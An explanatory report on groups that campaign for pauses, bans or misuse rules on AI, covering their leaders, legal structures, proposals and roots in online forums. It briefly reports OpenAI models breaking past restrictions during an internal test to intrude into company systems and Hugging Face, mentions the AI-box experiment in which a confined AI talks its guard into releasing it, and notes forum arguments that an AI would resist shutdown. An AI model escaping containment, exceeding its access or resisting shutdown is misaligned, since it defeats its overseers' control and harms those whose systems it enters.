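# Organisations that campaign for government limits on AI development and misuse, and who leads them

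## Is there such an organisation, and who leads it?

Several organisations campaign for governments to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) or to outlaw harmful uses of it. No one person leads them all. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded in Utrecht in May 2023. Maxime Fournes is now its chief executive. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies lawmakers. The Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are older American nonprofits that worked on grant-making and research before they took up campaigning. Public First Action, which two former members of the US Congress set up in 2025, spends money on elections.

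Most of the groups are only a few years old and emerged alongside large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which can now write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but the laboratories carried on, and PauseAI held its first protest two months later. Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, signed the letter. According to the CBS News article *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he still wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems.

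Few of these campaigners object to AI itself. After the newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, someone commenting on PauseAI's behalf rejected the label "anti-AI", and the editors added a note that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI.

### What the groups want to limit

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and usually among the most expensive to train. Chess programs and software that reads hospital scans are not frontier models. *Superintelligence* means AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Bills define it differently, and the wording matters because a regulator who wants to prevent superintelligence has to decide whether a system would qualify before anyone has built it.

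Ability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers often tie legal duties to *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers have a rule of thumb for it. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs roughly

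6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would cover this model but not the same model trained on half the text. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. This method is attractive because a company can work out the figure before it starts training. But engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold then misses models that its drafters would have wanted to cover.

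A *pause*, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to training more powerful models until a stated condition is met. A *ban* is a standing legal prohibition on building a defined kind of system, such as superintelligence. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. For example, a company that trains a stronger model every four months would train none under a pause until the condition was met, while under pacing it might train one every eight months. A ban on superintelligence would not affect its schedule until a planned model looked likely to meet the legal definition.

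People, including politicians and reporters, mix up terms such as "pause" and "pacing". Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate, backed a pause in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). "Pacing" is the industry's own word. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for technical and governance tools to buy time. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports on the petition and also describes industry leaders as "joining calls for a pause", although asking for tools that could buy time does not commit anyone to halting anything.

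### Why misuse and loss of control need different laws

*Misuse* is harm people do with AI, such as building weapons, attacking computers or committing fraud. *Loss of control* is harm done by AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them. Fournes told Turkey's Anadolu Agency that both endanger banks and communications networks. Sabah carried the interview in *Yapay zeka uzmanından dünyayı sarsacak uyarı* in November 2026.

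If a gang uses a model to find holes in a bank's network and then empties the accounts, the police have somebody to prosecute, because the gang intended the harm. A legislature can also require the company that sells the model to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious customers, and explain publicly how it handles the danger. California already requires the biggest AI companies to report how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, as Rodriguez notes in *It's still up to us in 2027*.

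In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their restrictions during an internal security test and broke into part of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Sabah reports that OpenAI confirmed this. No criminal customer was involved, so a law against hacking with AI would have had no hacker to punish. A safety check before public release would have come too late, because the damage occurred in testing. Any law aimed at this kind of event has to govern what companies do internally, through measures such as standards for containing models under test, outside inspectors, or a power to stop a training run.

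That is mostly why campaigners who chiefly fear loss of control ask for halts, while those who chiefly fear misuse ask for safeguards around products. The two sets of laws overlap. A duty to report incidents helps with either danger, and a pause would also keep stronger tools from criminals. But the overlap is limited, because a company could screen its customers perfectly and still lose control of a model in its own building.

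### The groups and their leaders

Meindertsma put his job on hold to start PauseAI, and by early 2026 he chaired its board and Fournes was chief executive, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, still headed it in November. The movement consists of an international body, PauseAI Global, and national groups that set their own strategies, typically through their own legal entities. Joseph Miller directs the British group, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, an account of a London protest in February 2026.

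The American group, PauseAI US, has broken away from PauseAI. Its founder, Holly Elmore, has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and was still its executive director in October 2026, when she appeared on Shapira's podcast in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*. Early that year PauseAI still listed her among the heads of its national chapters. By September the two organisations had "split acrimoniously", according to *Open Thread 451*, a widely read Astral Codex Ten post that sided with the international body and called the Americans hostile and annoying. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, also describes PauseAI US as a distinct entity with different leaders and a different approach.

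The table gives the position at the end of November 2026. The date after each name is when it was last confirmed, so the names dated 2025 could be out of date. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which appears in one row, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, a lower threshold than superintelligence.

| Group | Year founded | Leader | Country | Main demand | Main method |
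|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023 | Maxime Fournes, chief executive (Nov 2026) | Netherlands, with groups in over 15 countries | Pause on advanced general-purpose AI, anchored in a treaty | Protests, volunteer groups, letters to politicians |
| PauseAI US | 2023 (first US protest) | Holly Elmore, executive director (Oct 2026) | United States | Pause on frontier development until it is safe | Volunteer groups, meetings with lawmakers |
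| ControlAI | 2023 | Andrea Miotti, founder (2025) | United Kingdom | Ban on superintelligence | Briefing lawmakers one by one |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, co-founders (2025) | United States | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Open letters, advertising, grants |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Malo Bourgon, chief executive; Nate Soares, president (2025) | United States | International halt to work towards superintelligence | Books, policy proposals, briefings |
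| Center for AI Safety, with its Action Fund | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks, director (2025); head of the Action Fund unconfirmed | United States | Slowdown through international agreements | Research, public statements, lobbying by the Action Fund |
| Encode | 2020 | Sneha Revanur, founder (2025) | United States | Safety and transparency rules, laws against harmful uses | Lobbying, youth organising |
| Public First Action | 2025 | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart (Oct 2026) | United States | Transparency, safeguards, export controls on AI chips | Election advertising |
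| Stop AI | 2024 | Unconfirmed; the group expelled co-founder Sam Kirchner in late 2025 | United States | Ban on AGI | Blockades of company offices |
| Stop the AI Race | Active by March 2026 | Unconfirmed | United States | Promise by company heads to pause if all rivals do | Protests at company offices |
| Irreplaceable | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

New groups keep appearing, and some change leaders within months. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, became executive director of Humans in Control on 10 August 2026, taking over from its founder, Vael Gates. The American group recruits across party lines. In Britain, Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug in late 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops.

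Humans First, another American group, began as a bipartisan movement and then appointed the Republican activist Amy Kremer as chair, while its progressive staff left to form their own organisation. This account comes from The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the whole field, but the change of chair and the split are probably accurate because they come from the group's own announcement. The Dossier also claims that donors connected with the Center for AI Safety in effect draft Kremer's message, which it infers from the funding and from where the group's incorporators worked. Sources sympathetic to these groups also need care. Gates (2026), in the round-up *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, warns that the organisations wrote most of the summaries themselves and that nobody has independently verified them.

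The Pro-Human AI Coalition comes closest to being an umbrella body, and says it has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Tomicah Tillemann is its chief executive, and his co-founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. The coalition's work includes coordinating policy and campaign messages, designing AI systems and shaping markets, but nothing in its programme gives Tillemann authority over the campaigns in the table. The members of such alliances can have little in common beyond a short text. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), for example, has endorsements from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

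### What the law lets each kind of group do

American campaigners choose between legal forms named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it must stay out of elections and limit its lobbying. Many charities opt for a fixed scale that lets them spend on lobbying an amount equal to 20% of the first $500,000 of yearly spending on their purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, and smaller shares after that, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $1 million a year can therefore spend up to $175,000 on lobbying, of which no more than a quarter can go towards urging the public to contact lawmakers about a bill. Explaining the risks of AI to a member of Congress without taking a side on particular legislation generally doesn't count towards the limit, so charities have more room to campaign than people tend to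 assume. PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3), reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters.

A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit on matters within its purpose and may do some election work, if elections are not its main activity. Donors get no tax deduction, but the group can usually keep their names private. Campaigners often run a charity alongside a 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. A super PAC exists for elections and may raise and spend unlimited sums, including from companies, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must publish its donors. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that works with three political committees, one backing Democrats, one backing Republicans and one backing both. Opponents of regulation also use super PACs. One of these, Leading the Future, started with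 more than $100 million from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

British law is stricter about charities' purposes and much stricter about election spending. A charity may campaign for a change in the law if the change would serve its charitable aims, but an organisation that exists to change the law cannot be a charity, and no charity may support a party or candidate. A group whose sole purpose is to ban superintelligence therefore has to operate as an ordinary company or association, without a charity's tax advantages, but it can lobby Parliament as much as it likes. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the super PAC, because non-party campaigners must register with the Electoral Commission once their election spending passes a threshold, and must then keep that spending below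 a legal cap.

### Who wants a ban, a pause or rules against misuse

ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and Stop AI want a ban. Stop AI's ban would have the lowest threshold, AGI, and so would cover systems well short of superintelligence. PauseAI and PauseAI US want governments to impose a pause. Stop the AI Race also wants a pause, but it asks company chief executives to promise publicly that they will pause if every other major company, including Chinese ones, does the same (Astral Codex Ten, *Open Thread 441*).

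The Center for AI Safety takes a position between a pause and pacing. It has committed to delivering the signatures on Team Human's *#TeamHuman* statement to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but doesn't specify a point at which anyone would have to stop. Encode and Public First Action want rules against misuse and transparency requirements for companies that build frontier models, but they don't call for a halt. The transparency requirements would also help somewhat against loss of control.

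The ban and the pause that campaigners propose are similar. The Future of Life Institute's ban would end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported building it, so it is a pause with demanding conditions. PauseAI's pause has no end date. Da Rui and Fournes call it an instrument that they would drop for a better one, and they hope for a treaty that imposes a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. If the conditions for safety were never met, both policies would continue indefinitely. They differ mainly in when they would take effect. PauseAI's would stop the next frontier training run, whereas a ban on superintelligence would let companies keep training stronger models until a regulator judged that the next one might be superintelligent.

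## How does political campaigning differ from discussion on forums and at hacker meetups?

Campaigners for a pause or a ban took most of their arguments from online forums, where people had been discussing the same dangers for more than twenty years. The forums' readers included wealthy donors and had friends inside the AI companies, yet before 2023 hardly any of them asked a legislature to limit AI. Most members who considered lobbying decided against it because they thought it would fail or make things worse.

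### What the forums and meetups did before 2023

The discussion began on mailing lists. In the 1990s the Extropians list brought together people who hoped technology would let them live for centuries, and some of them wondered what a machine smarter than its makers would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who helped found MIRI, started his own list, SL4, in the early 2000s. In 2002 he twice played a confined AI over text chat, and both times he persuaded the person guarding the AI to let it out. He refused to publish the transcripts, so people argued for years about how he had done it.

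Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in 2009 as a site for essays on clear thinking, and it became the main place to argue about AI risk. The Effective Altruism Forum followed in 2014. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them chose to focus on AI. A typical post on either site might explain why an AI would resist being switched off, or offer a mathematical result about how an ideal agent makes decisions, and dozens of commenters would then criticise it in detail. People who wrote well on the forums also attracted grants, and some were hired by MIRI or the safety teams of AI companies.

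Forum readers also met in pubs and shared houses. By 2022 there were weekend hackathons, where small teams worked on a technical problem, such as tracing how a language model chooses its next word, and judges gave prizes for the best write-ups. Participants at these gatherings weren't expected to produce a draft bill or a list of legislators to call.

The people building AI went to many of the same events. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor in their company, through a 2010 conference that MIRI ran under its former name. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made fun of this arrangement in an essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He imagined Exxon and Greenpeace as branches of one "fossil fuel community" who attended the same parties, until Greta Thunberg got bored of protesting and became a coal baron. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a LessWrong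 post that took up the comparison, called the real situation "kind of weird". One reader drew a different lesson from fossil fuels, arguing that if people had understood the danger at the start of the industrial revolution, they could have used coal and oil briefly and moved on, giving up some growth, and that AI is still at that early stage.

Research groups from these circles at Oxford and Cambridge did brief officials on AI risk, but they had little to do with voters and seldom asked for a halt. Part of the thinking was that governments in a crisis turn to experts they already trust and will then take drastic steps, as they did with the Covid lockdowns. They might not consult people who had spent the previous years organising protests.

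### Why members argued against seeking regulation

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, spent months in 2022 asking people in her circle why they did not try to slow AI down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) collects their answers, including three from Alexander. He worried that pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow American progress, so people elsewhere, who might be less careful, would win the race to build the decisive system. He also worried that criticism would discourage the most conscientious companies and leave the field to reckless ones. He thought worldwide coordination could in principle prevent this but would be extremely hard to arrange.

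His third point was that a campaign against AI companies' work could destroy the goodwill of AI researchers, which had helped safety advocates get a hearing inside the companies. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected any attempt at regulation to fail because politicians and voters like jobs and cures for diseases. He also thought the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites.

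One forum member made a more careful version of this argument. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists almost all agree about the harm. AI had no separate profession like climatology, and its acknowledged experts mostly worked for the industry, so it seemed wiser to the member to win those experts over before calling for bans. The member later changed sides, partly because their estimate of when AGI would arrive had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left less time to persuade people.

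Members also distrusted politics. Yudkowsky had warned in a 2007 essay that political subjects make people reason like partisans, and LessWrong largely avoided party politics from then on. Some feared that one party would adopt AI safety and the other would oppose it for that reason, as had happened with climate change in the United States. Many doubted that regulators could write sensible rules for systems that did not exist yet and that even specialists didn't understand.

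### Grace's replies

Grace published her essay three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. She first complained of a double standard: people around her had spent some fifteen years on the extraordinarily ambitious project of trying to design a superhuman AI that would be safe for everyone, yet they dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She counted three things as slowing down, which were reducing the pace of AI research overall, moving effort from riskier to safer work, and halting particular kinds of work until researchers had strong evidence that they were safe. Today's proposals for a pause fall under the third.

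She replied to people who thought technology unstoppable that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided cloning people or editing their genes, without much formal coordination. These cases show that societies sometimes give up profitable technologies. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that refuses to clone people does not fear that a rival with clones will overpower it. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Restraint has limited the number of countries that have them but has not prevented an arms race.

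She answered the race argument with a simple game. Two sides each have ten units of wealth, and each decides whether to build a dangerous AI, which costs one unit. If only one side builds and the world survives, the builder takes the other side's ten units. If anyone builds, there is a chance that both sides lose everything. The table gives one side's average result when that chance is 50%.

| | The other side builds | The other side refrains |
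|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −6 | −1 |
| This side refrains | −10 | 0 |

If the other side builds, building is the smaller loss (−6 against −10), but if it refrains, refraining is better (0 against −1). Each side therefore wants to match what it expects the other to do, so talking to the rival becomes worthwhile.

The result depends on *p*, the chance of disaster. If the other side refrains, building brings 9 − 20*p* on average, which beats refraining only if *p* is below 45%. If the other side builds, building brings −1 − 10*p* and refraining brings −10, so building is better if *p* is below 90%. Below 45%, each side should therefore build whatever the other does, as in an ordinary arms race. Above 90%, neither should ever build. Grace says she made the numbers up and that the real stakes would put the boundaries elsewhere. Even so, the game shows that "we are in a race" is partly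 a claim about how dangerous AI is. A government that puts the danger at 5% would race under these rules, so a campaigner would have to convince it that the danger is greater before a deal looked attractive.

She also tried a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing catastrophe, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The best policy is still to put everything into safety, because half of the benefit spills over to the rival, who will probably win. That conclusion depends heavily on the spillover. In a dialogue in the essay, one of her friends objects that a rival may not use the safety research, and she concedes that the question is complicated.

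She objected to the word "defecting" for campaigns that would upset friends in the industry. In surveys, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, so many researchers might welcome more caution. She accepted that companies could retaliate, but thought safety advocates should describe such campaigns as a risk to themselves rather than a moral failing. And if people with friends at the companies felt unable to campaign, someone else could do it. She applied the same reasoning to countries. If fear of China is all that stops the United States from regulating, China is well placed to propose that both slow down.

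She argued that even ignorant regulators can slow an activity, because that takes much less understanding than steering it well, and clumsy rules slow things down every day, usually by accident. This works if the aim is to slow AI in general, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants a particular danger dealt with, because a clumsy rule can also hold up safety research or protect the largest companies from competitors.

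She was more optimistic than her friends about persuading the public, though she said she was not confident. Her evidence was mostly conversations with taxi drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist, who had little trouble following the argument. She also thought even a year's delay would be valuable, because safety research would continue and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020. Her lists of objections don't include the fear of partisanship, so she left it largely unanswered.

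The essay ends by tentatively supporting a slowdown in AI and urging people to think about it. LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* page, which indexes posts on the subject, lists the essay with 558 points from readers' votes and 182 comments. An April 2022 post by a member called lc, who wanted to persuade top researchers to stop working on AGI, received 687 points. So the idea was popular on the site before anyone had built an organisation around it. Some readers liked Grace's reasoning but still opposed a slowdown, because they thought chips would keep improving in the meantime and AI might then advance suddenly.

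### How PauseAI grew out of a chat group

Joep Meindertsma first became worried about AI after hearing a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By the time ChatGPT was released, he had spent several years reading about AI safety and had some experience with online politics. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he had co-founded Argu, an open-source platform meant to involve people in public decisions. Soon after ChatGPT's release, he set up a group on the chat service Discord for people who wanted to halt AI development.

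Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) dates this online organising to around the time of the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which also inspired PauseAI's name. The group was officially founded in May. PauseAI describes a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as its first public action, and da Rui and Fournes say that only a handful of people took part. An early PauseAI list dates that protest to 23 May, but also includes protests outside Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco a few days earlier, so the group's beginnings were probably less orderly than its later account suggests.

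Members held weekly group calls, and people who had never organised anything began handing out flyers or writing to politicians in their own countries. Some attracted enough helpers to form a national chapter with its own Discord server and weekly calls. Da Rui and Fournes compare this early growth to a random walk, because a group could collapse when one or two people got busy or moved away. PauseAI later funded two contractors, who helped run its first training conference in 2025, where dozens of volunteers from different chapters learned to lobby and organise.

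For a long time PauseAI worked like a forum. A leadership team of about twenty people shaped its direction, but different members turned up to each meeting, and they made decisions in a sprawling Discord server. In December 2025 a small paid executive team took over. Chapters now sign up to a common mission, message and code of conduct, and use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke.

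An open chat group has no clear line between members and other participants, and in April 2026 that became a serious problem for PauseAI. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes how the suspect in an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been active on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. A forum's moderators might also have faced questions about such a user, but few people would have treated his posts as the conduct of a political movement.

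### Forum and campaign, point by point

| | Forum or meetup | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Other members, AI researchers, donors | Lawmakers, reporters, voters |
| Demand | None in common | One, which local groups may not contradict |
| Leader | Moderators, who can remove a post but cannot speak for members | A named chief executive or director, usually with a board |
| Legal duties | Mainly those of any website or event host | Lobbying rules, limits on charities, notice of marches, duties to staff |
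| Measurable output | Posts, votes, comments, research | Meetings with lawmakers, emails, signatures, turnout |

The difference in demands affects how people write. Grace could say that she might "go either way" on whether to slow AI soon, and forum readers tend to respect that kind of uncertainty, but a campaign can't use it as a slogan. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs one clear demand to organise around, even if its leaders are open to other policies. A campaign therefore represents its members' beliefs somewhat less accurately, and members have to accept a slogan that few of them would have written in a forum post.

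Some of the legal duties of campaigning depend on whether the campaigner is paid. American federal law requires professional lobbyists to register once their work passes certain thresholds. A volunteer who visits a congressional office does not have to register, and neither does someone who posts on LessWrong. Other duties apply to volunteers too. For example, anyone organising a protest march in London normally has to give the police at least six days' written notice.

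Campaign actions such as emails to representatives are easier to count than changes of mind on a forum, although PauseAI had no participation figures until 2026, when it introduced a tool for sending these emails. The number of emails is a poor measure of their effect, but lawmakers do seem to notice when they get none. An Australian volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and got a meeting, where the politician's staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe, since surveys showed that about four in five people worried about AI's negative effects, but later concluded that worrying about AI is very different from contacting an MP. Forum discussion can make more people worry about AI without leading more of them to write to politicians.

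### What the forums still provide

In 2026, da Rui and Fournes appealed for money on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Potential donors asked questions in the comments, and PauseAI volunteers described their work. One volunteer, a maths teacher who became a founding director of PauseAI Australia, had learned about AI risk mainly from LessWrong posts. PauseAI's German chapter looks for local organisers in effective altruism and AI safety groups.

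Campaigners also depend on the forums for ideas and evidence. The Australian chapter's volunteers told a technical researcher in the thread that their meetings with politicians could not work without research to cite. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, makes a strong case in principle for holding back AI's abilities, then considers whether this is feasible. It is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international restraint. A lobbyist would struggle to use such a mixed verdict in a meeting, but would benefit from knowing the objections in advance.

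The most useful criticism comes from people who attended the events. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people at an assembly after the February 2026 protest in London had converged on the demand for a pause "of their own accord". A forum member who attended replied that this had not happened. By their account, people at the tables had listed their various concerns, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organising groups had agreed on the pause before the march. The same person complained that PauseAI's speaker that day never mentioned extinction. This account carries more weight here than the organisers' own, since the organisers were raising money.

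### Where members still disagree

Members who accept that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether a mass movement will help. One commenter passed on a worry from a private group chat that a large movement creates political power which others can capture. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways and which critics later accused of serving them. AI companies could likewise capture a new regulator and use it to entrench themselves. Someone answered that this is an argument against all regulation, because any attempt to regulate needs political support. The commenter replied that quiet diplomacy might be less risky than a public campaign. Da Rui thinks a precise demand offers some protection, because supporters can tell when a politician has swapped it for something else.

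A campaign's own members may also shift its focus. The PauseAI Australia director estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. The chapter keeps steering its messages to politicians back to extinction, but this will probably get harder as the group grows.

Another dispute is over how much public opinion matters. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed out that the US government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public campaign for it. Fournes replied that a government can reverse such a decision as quickly as it made it, whereas a lasting international agreement would need steady support. He conceded that the ban counts against the strong claim that politicians never act without public pressure. But it is weaker evidence about a treaty, which would have to outlast several governments.

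The CeSIA commenter also asked why people who favour a slowdown seem reluctant to associate with PauseAI, given that the Future of Life Institute gathered far more support for a similar statement. Fournes attributed the gap to the institute's greater reach, since it spent $17 million in 2024, and added that scientists such as Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI. A shortage of money could explain the number of signatures, but it doesn't explain why prominent people who share the concern stay away.

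Technical research and public campaigning compete for many of the same people, and each side thinks the other underestimates the risks of its own work. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher Ngo described ways public advocacy can backfire. A reader agreed but said technical work has similar risks, since safety researchers might make progress too slowly to matter or speed up the race by drawing talented people into AI. Some campaigners go further and suspect that much so-called safety research helps companies build stronger models. Their critics say this view is a disastrous mistake, because companies will keep building stronger models anyway and somebody has to work out how to control them.

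The old disagreement over how to treat friends in the industry has become more bitter. Elmore publicly condemns people who join AI companies and sometimes attacks safety advocates who mix with the companies' staff. One of her targets complained in the comments on da Rui and Fournes's post that she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. The development director of PauseAI US defended her, saying that people who announce a job at an AI company otherwise hear almost nothing but praise. A reader considering a donation looked through her posts and liked much of what was there, but was still undecided.

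## How do PauseAI and the protest groups campaign?

PauseAI holds marches, but most of its daily work is recruiting volunteers and teaching them to lobby. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, worked as a machine learning engineer for about ten years, then campaigned full-time without pay for two years, mostly to build the French chapter. When PauseAI announced his promotion in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, it pointed to about 30 press articles on that chapter's protests and to podcast episodes with more than 100,000 views.

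Fournes now sets the strategy and controls the budget. At PauseAI, the organising director, Irina Tavera, runs campaigns and manages the heads of the national chapters. The communications director, Jonathan Moody, handles messaging and the press. If a national newspaper calls a local group, the group has to pass the request to Moody.

By October 2026 the federation had groups in 17 countries, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva also published as *Pull the plug*. Some are much stronger than others. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. In Britain, Joseph Miller estimated in early 2026 that about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month, and that perhaps 100 would reliably turn up when asked.

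Far more people have applied to help since then. PauseAI was getting about 50 applications a week before the summer. That doubled after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and 681 people signed up in the September week when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These are PauseAI's own figures, and the British numbers suggest that only a small share of applicants become regulars.

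PauseAI's German chapter has a routine for starting local groups. A full-time volunteer finds someone willing to lead, plans a first event with them, travels to the city and helps hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter supplies topics for its meetings and keeps it going if the leader leaves. PauseAI wants each leader to train other leaders, so that growth doesn't depend on how many staff it can afford.

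### What PauseAI wants governments to sign

The proposal that PauseAI (2024) put on its website in October 2024 starts with a summit of national leaders, who would negotiate a treaty for every member state of the United Nations to sign. The treaty would set up an international AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A company that wanted to build a new model would then go through these steps:

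1. It asks the agency for permission to train any model above a certain size. PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example.
2. If the model is a general one more powerful than GPT-4, the agency refuses unless somebody can guarantee its safety.
3. If training goes ahead, overseers monitor it.
4. Before release, the agency evaluates the finished model and independent testers look for dangerous capabilities. The company may release it only if they find none.

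One billion parameters is a very low threshold, since a phone can run a model of that size. With 20 trillion tokens of training text, it would take about

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

The stricter rule for models beyond GPT-4 applies above 10²⁵ operations, about 80 times the lower threshold. It also applies to any model that has more than 1 trillion parameters or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. The agency would therefore have to handle applications from universities and small firms whose models were far behind the frontier.

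The rule about expected ability would cover powerful models that a company had found a way to train with little compute, but the agency would have to predict what a model could do before anyone had trained it. GPT-4 is also a dated standard, since the frontier models of 2026 are far more capable. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the compute limit would have applied to GPT-4 itself.

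To catch secret training runs, inspectors would track the specialised chips that AI companies use, visit data centres and chip factories, watch electricity use and money flows, and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this can work because so few companies make the chips. Software that does one narrow job would be exempt.

PauseAI accepts that enforcement will get harder as training gets cheaper. It expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Before then, it says, governments should consider limiting improvements in computer hardware and restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, much as they ban illegal pornography. A long enough pause would therefore also restrict chip design and academic publishing, which goes much further than a halt at a handful of companies.

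Even a provably safe superintelligence would need democratic control under the proposal. The British chapter suggests letting any sufficiently large group of countries veto the release of a superhuman system, which would let them bargain for a share of its benefits. In the chapter's version, the agency would control any such system before release and could use it to enforce the treaty. That would make the agency extraordinarily powerful, so it would matter a great deal who ran it. The chapter mostly defers to MIRI for detailed treaty drafts.

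In another version of the text, PauseAI is less patient with diplomacy, complaining that the AI summits have produced nothing binding and asking for a faster way of making treaties. The United States and China would both have to take part, and every country would need to support the result, but no single country could veto it. These requirements are hard to combine, because if China's participation is crucial, China can block the treaty by staying away, whatever the voting rules are.

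PauseAI has also changed its position on countries acting alone. In its 2024 text, it urged individual countries to impose the pause immediately, "especially the US (or California, specifically)", while admitting that no country would keep it up for long without the others. By mid-2026 its leaders said they were asking for a binding treaty and never for a unilateral pause. They feared people would otherwise understand the proposal as a plan for the West to stop and China to win.

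### From public pressure to a treaty

PauseAI claims in its *Theory of Change* that its proposal already has plenty of support. It cites the figure that 86% of AI researchers consider the problem of controlling AI real and important, and says that most of the public wants AI to slow down. It blames the lack of a pause on a race in which every company and country wants to have the most powerful model first.

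Fournes and his colleagues think politicians also lack a reason to act. They describe a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it, but does nothing, because she would have to fight a rich industry that her own government is courting, and no voter has written to her about it. Similarly, at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

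The plan is therefore to organise worried people into a bloc of voters that politicians can see and count. Once some governments find that acting on AI wins them support, others should find it politically harder to hold out. PauseAI thinks a treaty also needs political will in several major powers, a finished enforcement scheme, and agreement among experts and officials that pausing is the responsible course. It mostly leaves persuading the experts and designing the enforcement scheme to other organisations, such as ControlAI and MIRI.

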